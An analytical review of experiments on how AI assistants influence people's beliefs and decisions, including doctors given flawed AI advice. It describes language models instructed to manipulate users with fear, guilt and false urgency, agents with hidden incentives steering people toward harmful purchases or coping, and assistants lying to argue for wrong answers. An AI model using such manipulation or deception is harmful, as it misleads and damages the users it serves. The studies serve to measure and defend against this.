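Akbulut and colleagues summarise the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the AI told to manipulate and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or about 3.4, where 1 would mean no difference.

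The assistant affected beliefs most in finance. In policy, both versions of the assistant changed beliefs more than the cards did, and the share of people willing to sign a petition rose from 34% to about 40%. The small rise in donations could have been due to chance. In health, the assistant with a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did, and only the assistant told to manipulate got more people to change sides than the cards did.

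Among people who talked to the AI told to manipulate, more strengthened their view in health (59%) than in finance (49%), so the table does not support the conclusion that people are harder to influence about their health than about their money. The assistant looks weak in health partly because the health cards were so effective. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards' form may explain this, since the health cards were supposed reviews by members of a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. The model's safeguards on medical subjects may also have made it a less helpful adviser. Participants rated the helpfulness of the AI with a goal at 2.7 out of 5 in health, against 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy.

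### More manipulation, but not always more effect

To measure the assistant's propensity to manipulate, the researchers had another language model search every reply in the policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the user's surroundings, sowing doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the assistant was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive.

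In policy, the AI told to manipulate used these techniques more than three times as often, but it was not significantly better at changing beliefs or prompting action. Maligning an out-group and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. Those appeals may have put people off, or the AI may have turned to them when people were already resisting.

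Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative techniques does not consistently predict how much it influences people. Their evidence supports this, but it does not show that the techniques make no difference. They counted techniques only in the policy domain. In finance, 49% of people strengthened their view when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 42% when it was not, and in health the instruction improved both measures of belief. The automated judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of mostly difficult ones.

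An appeal to fear might also sway people who know little about a policy and annoy people who know a lot, so that the two effects cancel out. No one can check this from the published results.

### Countries, and the groups nobody compared

Akbulut and colleagues analyse only one characteristic of participants, their country. For every outcome in every domain, at least two countries differed. India differed from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most differences between Britain and the United States were not significant. In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely than the others to take action but less likely to strengthen their views.

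These differences are in how often people showed an outcome, not in how much the assistant influenced them. The tests combined the experimental conditions within each country. If people in one country sign petitions more readily than people in another, the first country will stand out even if the assistant has no effect there. To show that Indian participants were more susceptible, the researchers would have to report the interaction between country and experimental condition, with the cards as the baseline in each country. The policies, the funds and the value of the bonuses also varied by country.

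The paper does not break down its results by participants' knowledge, experience with AI, age, education or any other personal characteristic, although all participants answered questions about their skill with AI and their attitude to it. In the finance studies, they also answered three standard questions on interest, inflation and spreading risk.

But participants answered the financial literacy questions after the conversation, so their answers are a poor guide to what they knew beforehand. One question asks whether a single company's shares are usually safer than a fund. Some participants had just read a card explaining that a fund holding 500 companies stays balanced if one of them fails, so they may have learnt the answer only ten minutes earlier. The researchers intend to release their data, which would let others compare participants by financial literacy, but those comparisons would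 have to allow for this problem.

The researchers also generated conversations in which a language model played the participant, with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to advice. They report how often the assistant used manipulative techniques in these conversations overall, but not by level of expertise. Comparing the levels would have revealed little about real novices anyway, because the researchers told one of the simulated novices that it usually lacked the information to resist suggestions and tended to accept advice.

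### Bad purchases and bad ways of coping

A smaller experiment gave assistants goals that were clearly against the user's interests. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three AI agents. Each person worked through three imaginary situations. In the financial group, these were buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and clothes. In the emotional group, they were low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

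Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. A shopper could choose a suitable product, one that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, or one with a low initial price and a subscription that made it expensive later. Someone who had quarrelled with a friend could deal with the problem actively, withdraw, vent or blame themselves. Participants rated the options, talked to the agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

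The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had instructions to earn points: 100 for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one. A third agent had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. All three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and received the participant's scores on a personality test.

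Giving the manipulative agent the list of strategies did not increase harmful choices. Participants switched to a harmful option in 59.6% of financial decisions when the agent had the list and 61.4% when it did not, and the figures for emotional decisions were just as close. In finance, 28.9% of people who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the agent without it. Most participants still called both agents helpful.

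Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, which resembles the finding about propensity in the policy studies. But even their plain manipulative agent was instructed to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions, and to consider the weaknesses that went with the user's personality. The experiment shows that an extra list of tactics had little added effect when the agent was already looking for weaknesses.

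### Which decisions were more affected?

Sabour and colleagues also conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions than in emotional ones, but this depends on how one measures the effect. An early version of their paper gives different figures for finance in its summary and its main results. The table compares the neutral agent with the manipulative agent that had no list of strategies.

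| Decisions | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial (summary) | 35.8% | 62.3% | 26.5 pp | 3.0 |
| Financial (main results) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 33.1 pp | 4.0 |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 29.5 pp | 5.0 |

The manipulative agent added slightly fewer percentage points in finance than in emotional decisions according to the summary's figures, but slightly more according to the main results. The odds ratio is higher for emotional decisions in both sets of figures. Sabour and colleagues also report Cohen's *h*, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. It is 0.68 in both domains, which fits the main results but not the summary. Finance can therefore look more, less or equally affected, depending on the measure.

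All of these measures are correct, but they disagree because the two kinds of decision began at different rates. Going from 12.8% to 42.3% more than triples the share of harmful choices, while going from 28.3% to 61.4% roughly doubles it, even though the second change is larger in percentage points. When two groups start at different rates and a manipulation adds the same number of percentage points to both, the odds ratios will nearly always differ, and vice versa. A researcher who tests for an interaction on only one scale may therefore find a moderator that would not appear on the other.

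Percentage points are better for estimating how much harm an assistant does because they correspond to a number of bad decisions. In the main results, the manipulative agent caused about 33 extra harmful choices per hundred financial decisions and about 30 per hundred emotional ones. Odds ratios are convenient in statistical models because they have no ceiling at 100%, but people often misread an odds ratio of 5 as "five times as likely". A later version of the paper reports odds ratios from a model that can account for each person making three decisions, but using such a model doesn't determine which scale matters.

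Sabour and colleagues base their claim about finance on another comparison. Across all three agents, participants switched to a harmful option in 49.4% of financial decisions and 32.2% of emotional ones. These averages include the neutral agent, and even with that agent, people made more harmful choices in finance, by 15.5 percentage points in the main results. Much of the gap therefore existed without manipulation. The harmful financial products may have looked more attractive than harmful emotional options such as withdrawing from a friend.

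### Self-esteem, employment and trust in AI

Unlike the DeepMind team, Sabour and colleagues measured personal characteristics before the conversations and reported how some of them related to people's choices. In financial decisions, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option (P = 0.03, meaning a relationship at least this strong would appear about 3% of the time if there were none). Unemployed people and people who trusted AI more also made more harmful choices, but the evidence was weaker (P = 0.08 and P = 0.09). In emotional decisions, people with a stronger sense of obligation to return favours and follow social norms did better (P = 0.008), and those with stronger emotional attachments may have done worse (P = 0.08).

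These results are useful as hypotheses. The survey covered at least fourteen characteristics, including five personality traits, so one or two relationships with a P value below 0.05 would not be surprising even if none of the characteristics mattered. Low self-esteem would be a moderator only if it made people more susceptible to manipulation, and it may just have made them worse at choosing products. The correlations that Sabour and colleagues describe are with harmful choices in general, so they don't show which is true.

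To protect participants, Sabour and colleagues also excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was receiving treatment, though these are the people one would most like to know about. The other participants imagined someone else's quarrel or criticism instead of describing their own. This was a responsible way to run the study, but its figures for "emotional" decisions come from fairly healthy people who were probably not upset.

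### Personal profiles and hidden incentives

A manipulator who knows something about the recipient should be able to choose a more effective approach. Shen and colleagues tested this in a study in which 1,035 people asked for everyday advice. Before the conversation, participants described their background, personality, moral values and life goals. The researchers gave this profile to only some of the agents.

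Most of the agents also had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign. Harmful incentives included making the user emotionally dependent on the assistant, normalising overwork, extracting private information, encouraging spending and pushing a particular worldview. Each had a benign counterpart, such as encouraging the user to seek support from friends or pointing out cheaper alternatives. Two other groups talked to agents with no hidden incentive, one with a profile and one without.

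Agents with a harmful incentive moved people's beliefs in the intended direction by an average of 9.7 points out of 100 without a profile and 10.4 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agents with a benign incentive had no reliable effect, with or without a profile. This does not necessarily mean that harmful aims are more persuasive in themselves. Shen and colleagues point out that people may already agree with a benign message, which leaves little room for their beliefs to move.

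The profile did not help much with predicting belief changes either. Four language models estimated how far each person's belief would shift. GPT-4o's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes when it was given only the conversation and the person's initial belief, and 0.45 when it was also given the person's demographics and personality scores. With the same added information, DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42.

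This does not show that people are equally susceptible, because personalisation concerns only what the sender knows, and two people can react very differently to an agent that knows nothing about either of them. The profiles may also have contained the wrong kind of information. An extraversion score is less useful to a manipulator than knowing that someone has just lost their job, which a user may mention in the first message. Shen and colleagues think that individual differences probably matter but that the group averages hid them.

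If a harmful agent swayed some people much more than others, belief changes should vary more with that agent than with a neutral one. Without a profile, they varied about equally, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20.6 points for the harmful agent and 20.5 for the neutral one. But this is a rough check, and it could miss substantial differences between people because their ratings varied so much anyway. If the true effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, and this was unrelated to how their ratings would otherwise have changed, the overall standard deviation would rise only to about 22, which would be hard to detect with roughly 170 people in each group.

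### A difference between domains is not a difference between people

The large effects in finance do not show that novices are easier to influence, even though most people know little about investment funds. Sabour and colleagues assigned people to domains at random and balanced the groups for personal characteristics, so the difference between financial and emotional decisions comes mainly from the tasks rather than the people who did them.

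In the DeepMind studies, at least four other things varied with the topic. Participants' prior knowledge differed. The policies were real, such as the funding of public broadcasting, so many participants would already have had opinions about them. Nobody could have known about the invented funds, although a trained investor could still judge the arguments for them. The stakes also differed, since people in the finance studies could gamble with an extra dollar and keep their original bonus, while donors to a cause gave up money the researchers had already promised them. The model's safeguards may have affected its advice on health more than its other advice. The comparison cards were also much more persuasive in health.

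Any of these could make the assistant appear more or less effective, even if all participants were equally knowledgeable and susceptible. To find out whether ignorance makes people easier to mislead, a researcher has to give experts and novices the same task and measure what they know before the assistant can teach them anything.

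## Wrong answers to reasoning questions: expertise, confidence and susceptibility scores

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come closer to that design. They recorded participants' answers to a set of questions, and their confidence in those answers, before any conversation with an assistant. Every question had a correct answer, so it is possible to tell whether the assistant helped or misled someone. They also asked participants how much they had studied the subjects, and gave many of them a questionnaire meant to measure how easily a person is persuaded.

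### Thirty questions and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each and rated their confidence in every answer from 0% to 100%. Half of the questions were about physics, and the rest were about probability, logic and general facts. In one, participants had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when somebody in a canoe on the pool drops a rock overboard (it goes down). In another, they had to say when a jar of sourdough starter was half full, if the starter doubles every day and fills the jar on day 10.

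Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes per question. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

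The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of them. In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed. Some participants received feedback by seeing the correct answer after each conversation, and the others did not.

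The table shows how many participants switched to the AI assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Question in the fifth conversation | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
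| 3 | The participant's most confident correct answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | The participant's most confident correct answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | A confident answer, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiment 3 is the clearest test of feedback because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. All participants had answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. With feedback, 67% switched if the assistant had been right four times and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the switching rate was therefore 46 percentage points higher when the assistant had been right than when it had been wrong. Without feedback, it was 10 points lower, which makes the interaction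 effect 56 points.

### Feedback protects some people and exposes others

Feedback more than halved the influence of the assistant that was always wrong, from 48% to 21%. But among people whose assistant had been right, those who knew about its good record were much more likely to follow it when it was wrong (67%) than those who did not (38%). With roughly fifty people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

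Jones and colleagues emphasise that trust in assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. Consistent with high initial trust, participants in Experiment 4 followed the AI in 83% of first conversations where it disagreed with them. But the results of Experiment 3 suggest that people can also gain trust, at least on questions where they would otherwise have kept their own answers. The first two experiments were unlikely to show this because around nine in ten people followed the good assistant with or without feedback.

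People without feedback noticed some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But rejecting several false answers did not make them warier in the fifth conversation. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

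Even people who saw the correct answers had trouble working out why the assistant was wrong. In Experiment 1, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the assistant had made mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the assistant that was always wrong, the average ratings were similar, at 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions. In Friestad and Wright's terms, feedback improved people's knowledge of the topic and of the persuader's record, but they remained unsure of its motives.

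Outside the laboratory, feedback is usually slower and harder to interpret. Someone who buys a fund on an assistant's advice may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice, and even then the result depends partly on luck. Someone who takes an assistant's advice on a quarrel will never know what would have happened otherwise. Lack of feedback is therefore a kind of vulnerability that depends on the question rather than the person asking it.

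### The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale

In the first three experiments, participants also filled in the 30-statement form of the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, or StP-II. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, developed the scale mainly to study why people fall for scams. They took statements from existing questionnaires in psychology and consumer research, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The full form has 54 statements. Both forms have ten subscales:

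| Subscale | What the statements are about |
|---|---|
| Premeditation | Considering the future consequences of one's actions |
| Consistency | Wanting to be consistent and to appear so |
| Sensation seeking | Wanting new and unusual experiences |
| Self-control | Resisting things that are fun but harmful |
| Social influence | Buying what other people will approve of |
| Similarity | Avoiding products that everyone else has |
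| Risk preferences | Willingness to gamble a day's income |
| Attitudes towards advertising | Believing that advertising benefits the public |
| Need for cognition | Enjoying or avoiding hard thinking |
| Uniqueness | Looking for unusual possessions |

Need for cognition is a person's inclination to think hard. It differs from intelligence and knowledge, since clever or well-informed people may still dislike it. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty developed a measure of need for cognition in the early 1980s. In their elaboration likelihood model, it is one of the things that motivate people to weigh arguments.

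The scale had only modest success at its original purpose. Modic and colleagues gave it to about 6,600 people who volunteered through a BBC website, and asked them how believable they had found ten kinds of fraudulent offer. The total score had a correlation of about 0.25 with believability and accounted for around 5% of the variation between people. Tang, Lam and Garrett (2024), in *Validation of the brief version of the Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale*, later confirmed that the short form measures ten distinct traits among Canadians of different ages and both sexes. Their result supports the questionnaire's consistency, but does not show that it identifies the people an AI assistant will persuade.

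Jones and colleagues provide some evidence that people with higher total susceptibility scores are slightly easier to persuade. Across the three experiments combined, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.9 percentage points more persuasion. Someone one standard deviation above the average would therefore be about 8 points more likely to switch than someone one below it. That difference is useful across a large population but a poor guide to how any individual will respond. It is also far smaller than the 46-point difference that the assistant's record made when people received feedback.

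Need for cognition accounted for most of the relationship. People who scored one standard deviation lower on it were 3.9 points more likely to switch to the assistant's answer, and their confidence moved 3.6 points further in its direction. After Jones and colleagues corrected for testing ten subscales, the relationship with confidence was still significant (P = 0.009), but the relationship with switching narrowly missed significance (P = 0.054). A favourable attitude to advertising was associated with a 3.2-point increase in switching and lower premeditation with a 2.5-point increase, but neither result was significant after the correction.

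*We will make you like our research*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post by the scale's developers, instead names premeditation as the strongest factor. This seems to refer to their statistical analysis of the questionnaire itself, in which premeditation accounted for the largest share of the variation in people's answers. But when Modic and colleagues considered all ten subscales together, premeditation had no detectable relationship with finding a fraudulent offer plausible. Social influence had the strongest relationship, and need for cognition had a weaker one. The two studies therefore conflict less than the blog post suggests.

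### Why a liking for hard thinking might help

Jones and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition were less willing to work through fluent counterarguments full of information. Resisting the assistant did take work, since it made false statements in 94% of the conversations where it argued for a wrong answer. It was more successful when it flattered people's intelligence, even early in the conversation, and less successful when it appealed to authority. These are correlations, like those with manipulative techniques in the DeepMind policy studies, and they do not establish that flattery changed anyone's mind. The model may have flattered people who were already starting to agree with it.

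An earlier experiment also suggests that need for cognition matters. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think for themselves about an AI system's suggestions. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestions did, but they helped people with a high need for cognition more than people with a low one. Such safeguards may therefore be less effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need them most.

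Other measures of people's thinking habits do not always show the same pattern. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of actively open-minded thinking judged an AI system's work less accurately (odds ratio 0.72). Perhaps people who are more open to other views are also more willing to consider an AI system's wrong answers.

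The questionnaire results in Jones and colleagues' experiments also have two problems. Participants filled in the scale after the conversations, and someone who has just learnt that an assistant fooled her four times may describe herself differently. Jones and colleagues also adjust for whether the assistant's answer was true, but do not report whether need for cognition helped people reject false answers more than true ones. If it made them reject both equally, it made them harder to persuade but no better at telling good advice from bad.

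### What confidence does

In all four experiments, people were less likely to switch if they had been more confident in their original answer. In Experiment 3, each extra 10 points of confidence lowered the odds of being persuaded by about 24% (a change of −0.28 in log-odds).

Suppose someone who is 60% confident has a 60% chance of being persuaded. Her odds of being persuaded are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and the natural logarithm of that is about 0.41. If she were 90% confident instead, her log-odds would be lower by 3 × 0.28 = 0.84, or −0.43. That corresponds to odds of 0.65 and a chance of 0.65/1.65, or about 39%.

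| Initial confidence | Odds of being persuaded | Chance of being persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.50 | 60% |
| 70% | 1.13 | 53% |
| 80% | 0.86 | 46% |
| 90% | 0.65 | 39% |

The 60% starting chance is only an example, and the fall in percentage points depends on it. If she had started with a 10% chance of being persuaded, the same change in confidence would have lowered it to about 5%.

Part of the effect arises because the experiments measure persuasion by whether people switch answers. If an assistant lowered two people's confidence by the same amount, someone who started at 60% might switch while someone who started at 90% did not. Jones and colleagues allow for this when they test whether an assistant persuades more people than chance would. They assume that someone who is 60% confident would switch by chance 20% of the time, and someone who is 90% confident 5% of the time.

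Jones and colleagues also did not assign confidence at random. People may be confident about questions where their answer is easy to defend, so making someone feel surer, for example by praising her judgement, would not necessarily protect her.

### Confidence is not knowledge

In Experiment 4, participants were on average 90% confident in the answer that the adviser challenged in the fifth conversation. Half of those answers were wrong because Jones and colleagues deliberately chose confident right answers and confident wrong answers equally often. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy even before this selection. Participants were at least 90% confident in about a fifth of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

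Resisting an assistant is good for someone who is right and bad for someone who is wrong. To separate the two, Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the assistant's answer did not depend on its track record. They then estimated how often the AI would succeed against people with different levels of confidence:

| Participant's original answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
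|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

Confidence mainly protected people who were right. If it were simply stubbornness, it should have made people who were wrong equally hard to correct, but the small decline among them could be due to chance. Confidence may have protected people who were right because they often had a reason for their answer and could compare the assistant's argument with it. In another part of Experiment 3, some participants received only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no argument to examine. Consistent with this explanation, those without feedback were no more likely to reject false hints than true ones.

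The assistant's concessions don't seem to explain the difference between right and wrong participants, which became slightly stronger when Jones and colleagues left out the conversations in which it conceded. The assistant conceded in 11% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer against someone who disagreed, perhaps because confident people who were right defended their answers better.

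By these estimates, the assistant would talk 60% of people out of a correct answer even when they were nearly certain of it. People who consult an assistant are often unsure. When people were 50% confident in their answer, the AI was about as successful at persuading them of a false answer as of a true one.

### Why expertise made no difference

Participants also reported how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, from "none" to "advanced", which meant a college major or professional experience. Those who had studied a subject more were not harder to persuade about it. There was no detectable relationship between study and persuasion in physics (P = 0.65), in logic (P = 0.92) or across all three subjects (P = 0.40). In probability, people with more study were easier to persuade (P = 0.036), but one such result among three subject tests is weak evidence.

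Jones and colleagues infer that expertise might be less useful for resisting persuasion than a willingness to think carefully. The result would also be consistent with *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a theoretical paper proposing that expertise in a subject is not associated with the ability to check a chatbot's output. That paper lists the proposal as one that researchers still need to test, particularly on tasks outside an expert's own field. Jones and colleagues asked questions in the field that people said they had studied, where one would expect expertise to help most.

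But few of the participants were experts. The first three experiments recruited psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth recruited adults online, with an average age of 37. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", which would be about thirty people per subject, so the comparison is mostly between people who had taken no course and people who had taken one or two. It also relies on what participants said they had studied. Two people may both report college-level physics when only one of them remembers it.

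The questions were also hard, even for someone who had studied the subject a little. Jones and colleagues wanted questions that people would often get wrong and would want to discuss. In a trial with 90 students, the average score was 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Only 19% answered the canoe question correctly. Many of the questions have an answer that seems obvious but is wrong, and a student who has come across Archimedes' principle may still choose it.

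In the experiments, people who had studied a subject more did only slightly better on it. If the reported coefficient of 0.07 in log-odds is for each step on the five-point scale, going from no study to advanced study would raise accuracy by only about 7 percentage points. On the same reading, it would raise confidence by about 4 points out of 100. Based on the figure for confidence from Experiment 3, those 4 points would lower the chance of being persuaded by at most 3 percentage points. Because the self-described experts were only slightly more accurate and confident than the others, an effect of expertise on persuasion would have been surprising.

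The choice of questions also removed one of the main advantages of knowledge, which is being right more often. In most of the experiments, everyone's first four conversations covered two questions they had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly. Someone who had got 20 of the 30 questions right therefore began these conversations with the same number of right and wrong answers as someone who had got 10 right. In everyday life, the first person would have fewer mistakes for an assistant to correct and more true beliefs to check its claims against.

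Finally, a measure of general resistance could miss the pattern that the elaboration likelihood model predicts, in which experts accept more true answers and fewer false ones. Jones and colleagues do not report the more relevant test, which is whether the gap between acceptance of true and false answers grows with expertise.

A college course in physics did not noticeably help people resist a fluent false argument about physics, so a company cannot assume that its educated users are safe from one. This null result is much weaker evidence about someone who has taught buoyancy for ten years. That person would probably recognise the canoe question at once and could explain why the water falls. Studying such people requires questions from their own work, such as the cases that researchers have given to doctors along with wrong advice.

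## Knowledge of the subject: doctors given wrong advice and voters given political arguments

Doctors are a good test of whether expertise protects people from bad advice, because exams and years of practice show that they know their subject, and a medical case usually has a right answer. Researchers were giving doctors wrong advice in experiments before ChatGPT appeared, partly to study automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

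### X-rays, mammograms and brain scans

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 265 doctors in the United States and Canada to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Of these, 138 were radiologists, who specialise in reading medical images. The other 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Every X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and each doctor received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that an AI system had produced them and others that an experienced radiologist had.

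Gaube and colleagues report how many doctors were right on both cases that came with wrong advice, and how many were right on neither. The rest must have been right on one, so these counts give each group's average accuracy with wrong advice. Adding the reported difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice gives the accuracy with right advice.

| Doctors | Both misleading cases right | Neither right | Accuracy with wrong advice | Accuracy with right advice | Difference |
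|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28% | 28% | 50% | 90% | 40 pp |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 17% | 42% | 38% | 75% | 38 pp |

The radiologists did better at the task than the others whether the advice was right or wrong, but the difference in performance between right and wrong advice was about as large for them. The interaction effect was under 3 percentage points, with radiologists slightly more affected by the quality of the advice, so there was no sign that expertise protected them.

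Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they got both misleading cases wrong, as 42% of non-specialists and 28% of radiologists did. Some of those non-specialists might have misread the X-rays without any advice, but the experiment had no group that worked without advice. For the same reason, the 40-point difference among radiologists combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice.

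Radiologists also rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, but this had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. An expert who expresses scepticism about AI in a questionnaire may therefore still follow its advice.

Two smaller studies compared people with different amounts of experience in the same job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust in the supposed product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery)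 on 20 brain scans, once with an AI program's markings and once without. On some scans, the program had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

The table shows how often readers sorted mammograms correctly, and how often they called a scan unremarkable when the program's finding was false.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Change | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding | Change |
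|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | −59.9 pp | 63.3% | 23.3% | −40.0 pp |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | −56.5 pp | 60.0% | 46.7% | −13.3 pp |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | −36.8 pp | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 |

In both studies, the effect of wrong advice differed greatly with experience. The difference between the least and most experienced readers was 23 percentage points for the mammograms and 40 for the brain scans. Within each study, the three groups started at nearly the same rate, so the conclusion is the same whether one compares percentage points or odds ratios.

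The brain-scan study is better designed for this purpose because it includes readings without AI, but it had only three readers at each level. One unusually careful experienced reader could be largely responsible for the zero in the last row. Even the most experienced mammogram readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Experience helped in these studies, but specialisation did not help in Gaube and colleagues' much larger one, and the reason is unclear. Their radiologists were mostly early in their careers, which would narrow the gap between the groups. More experienced radiologists made more accurate diagnoses in that study, but none of the characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would follow wrong advice. The researchers also chose some X-rays with abnormalities in places where doctors are known to miss them, so the cases may have been hard for specialists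 too. A later X-ray experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, was inconclusive on this question. It recruited 223 of the planned 256 doctors and, according to its report, may have missed small differences between specialists and others.

### Language models with planted errors

These systems gave doctors a label or marked a spot on an image. A language model can also explain its suggestion. The explanation could give an expert more to check, but it could also give her more reasons to believe a wrong answer.

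*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors scored everyone's reasoning without knowing who had received the errors.

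Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate how much a wrong recommendation affected the doctors who read it. Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, accuracy on those cases fell by about 40 points among those who consulted it.

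The course did not make the doctors immune to wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so whether the course helped is unknown. In a later trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who did not see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

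The lights showed the doctors when to doubt the adviser, which Friestad and Wright would call knowledge of the persuader, but gave them no medical information. The lights still helped, which suggests that some doctors already had the medical knowledge to do better but had not used it. However, with 44 and 72 participants, the trials could detect only very large differences between junior and senior doctors.

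### Specialists, students and laypeople

A study with a much wider range of expertise appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Xuhai "Orson" Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people, including laypeople, medical students and primary care doctors, an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's university department, reports that explanations written by a language model had the largest effects on laypeople, raising their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowering it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

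Xu argues that an expert compares the AI's reasoning with what she already knows, while a novice treats the reasoning as part of the evidence. This fits the elaboration likelihood model well. If experience with many real cases is what matters, it also explains why a student might do worse than a doctor despite having read the same textbooks more recently.

But the doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement, and explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. Gaube and colleagues showed their radiologists the suggested diagnosis together with the X-ray. That may be one reason why wrong advice affected specialists so much in their experiment, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

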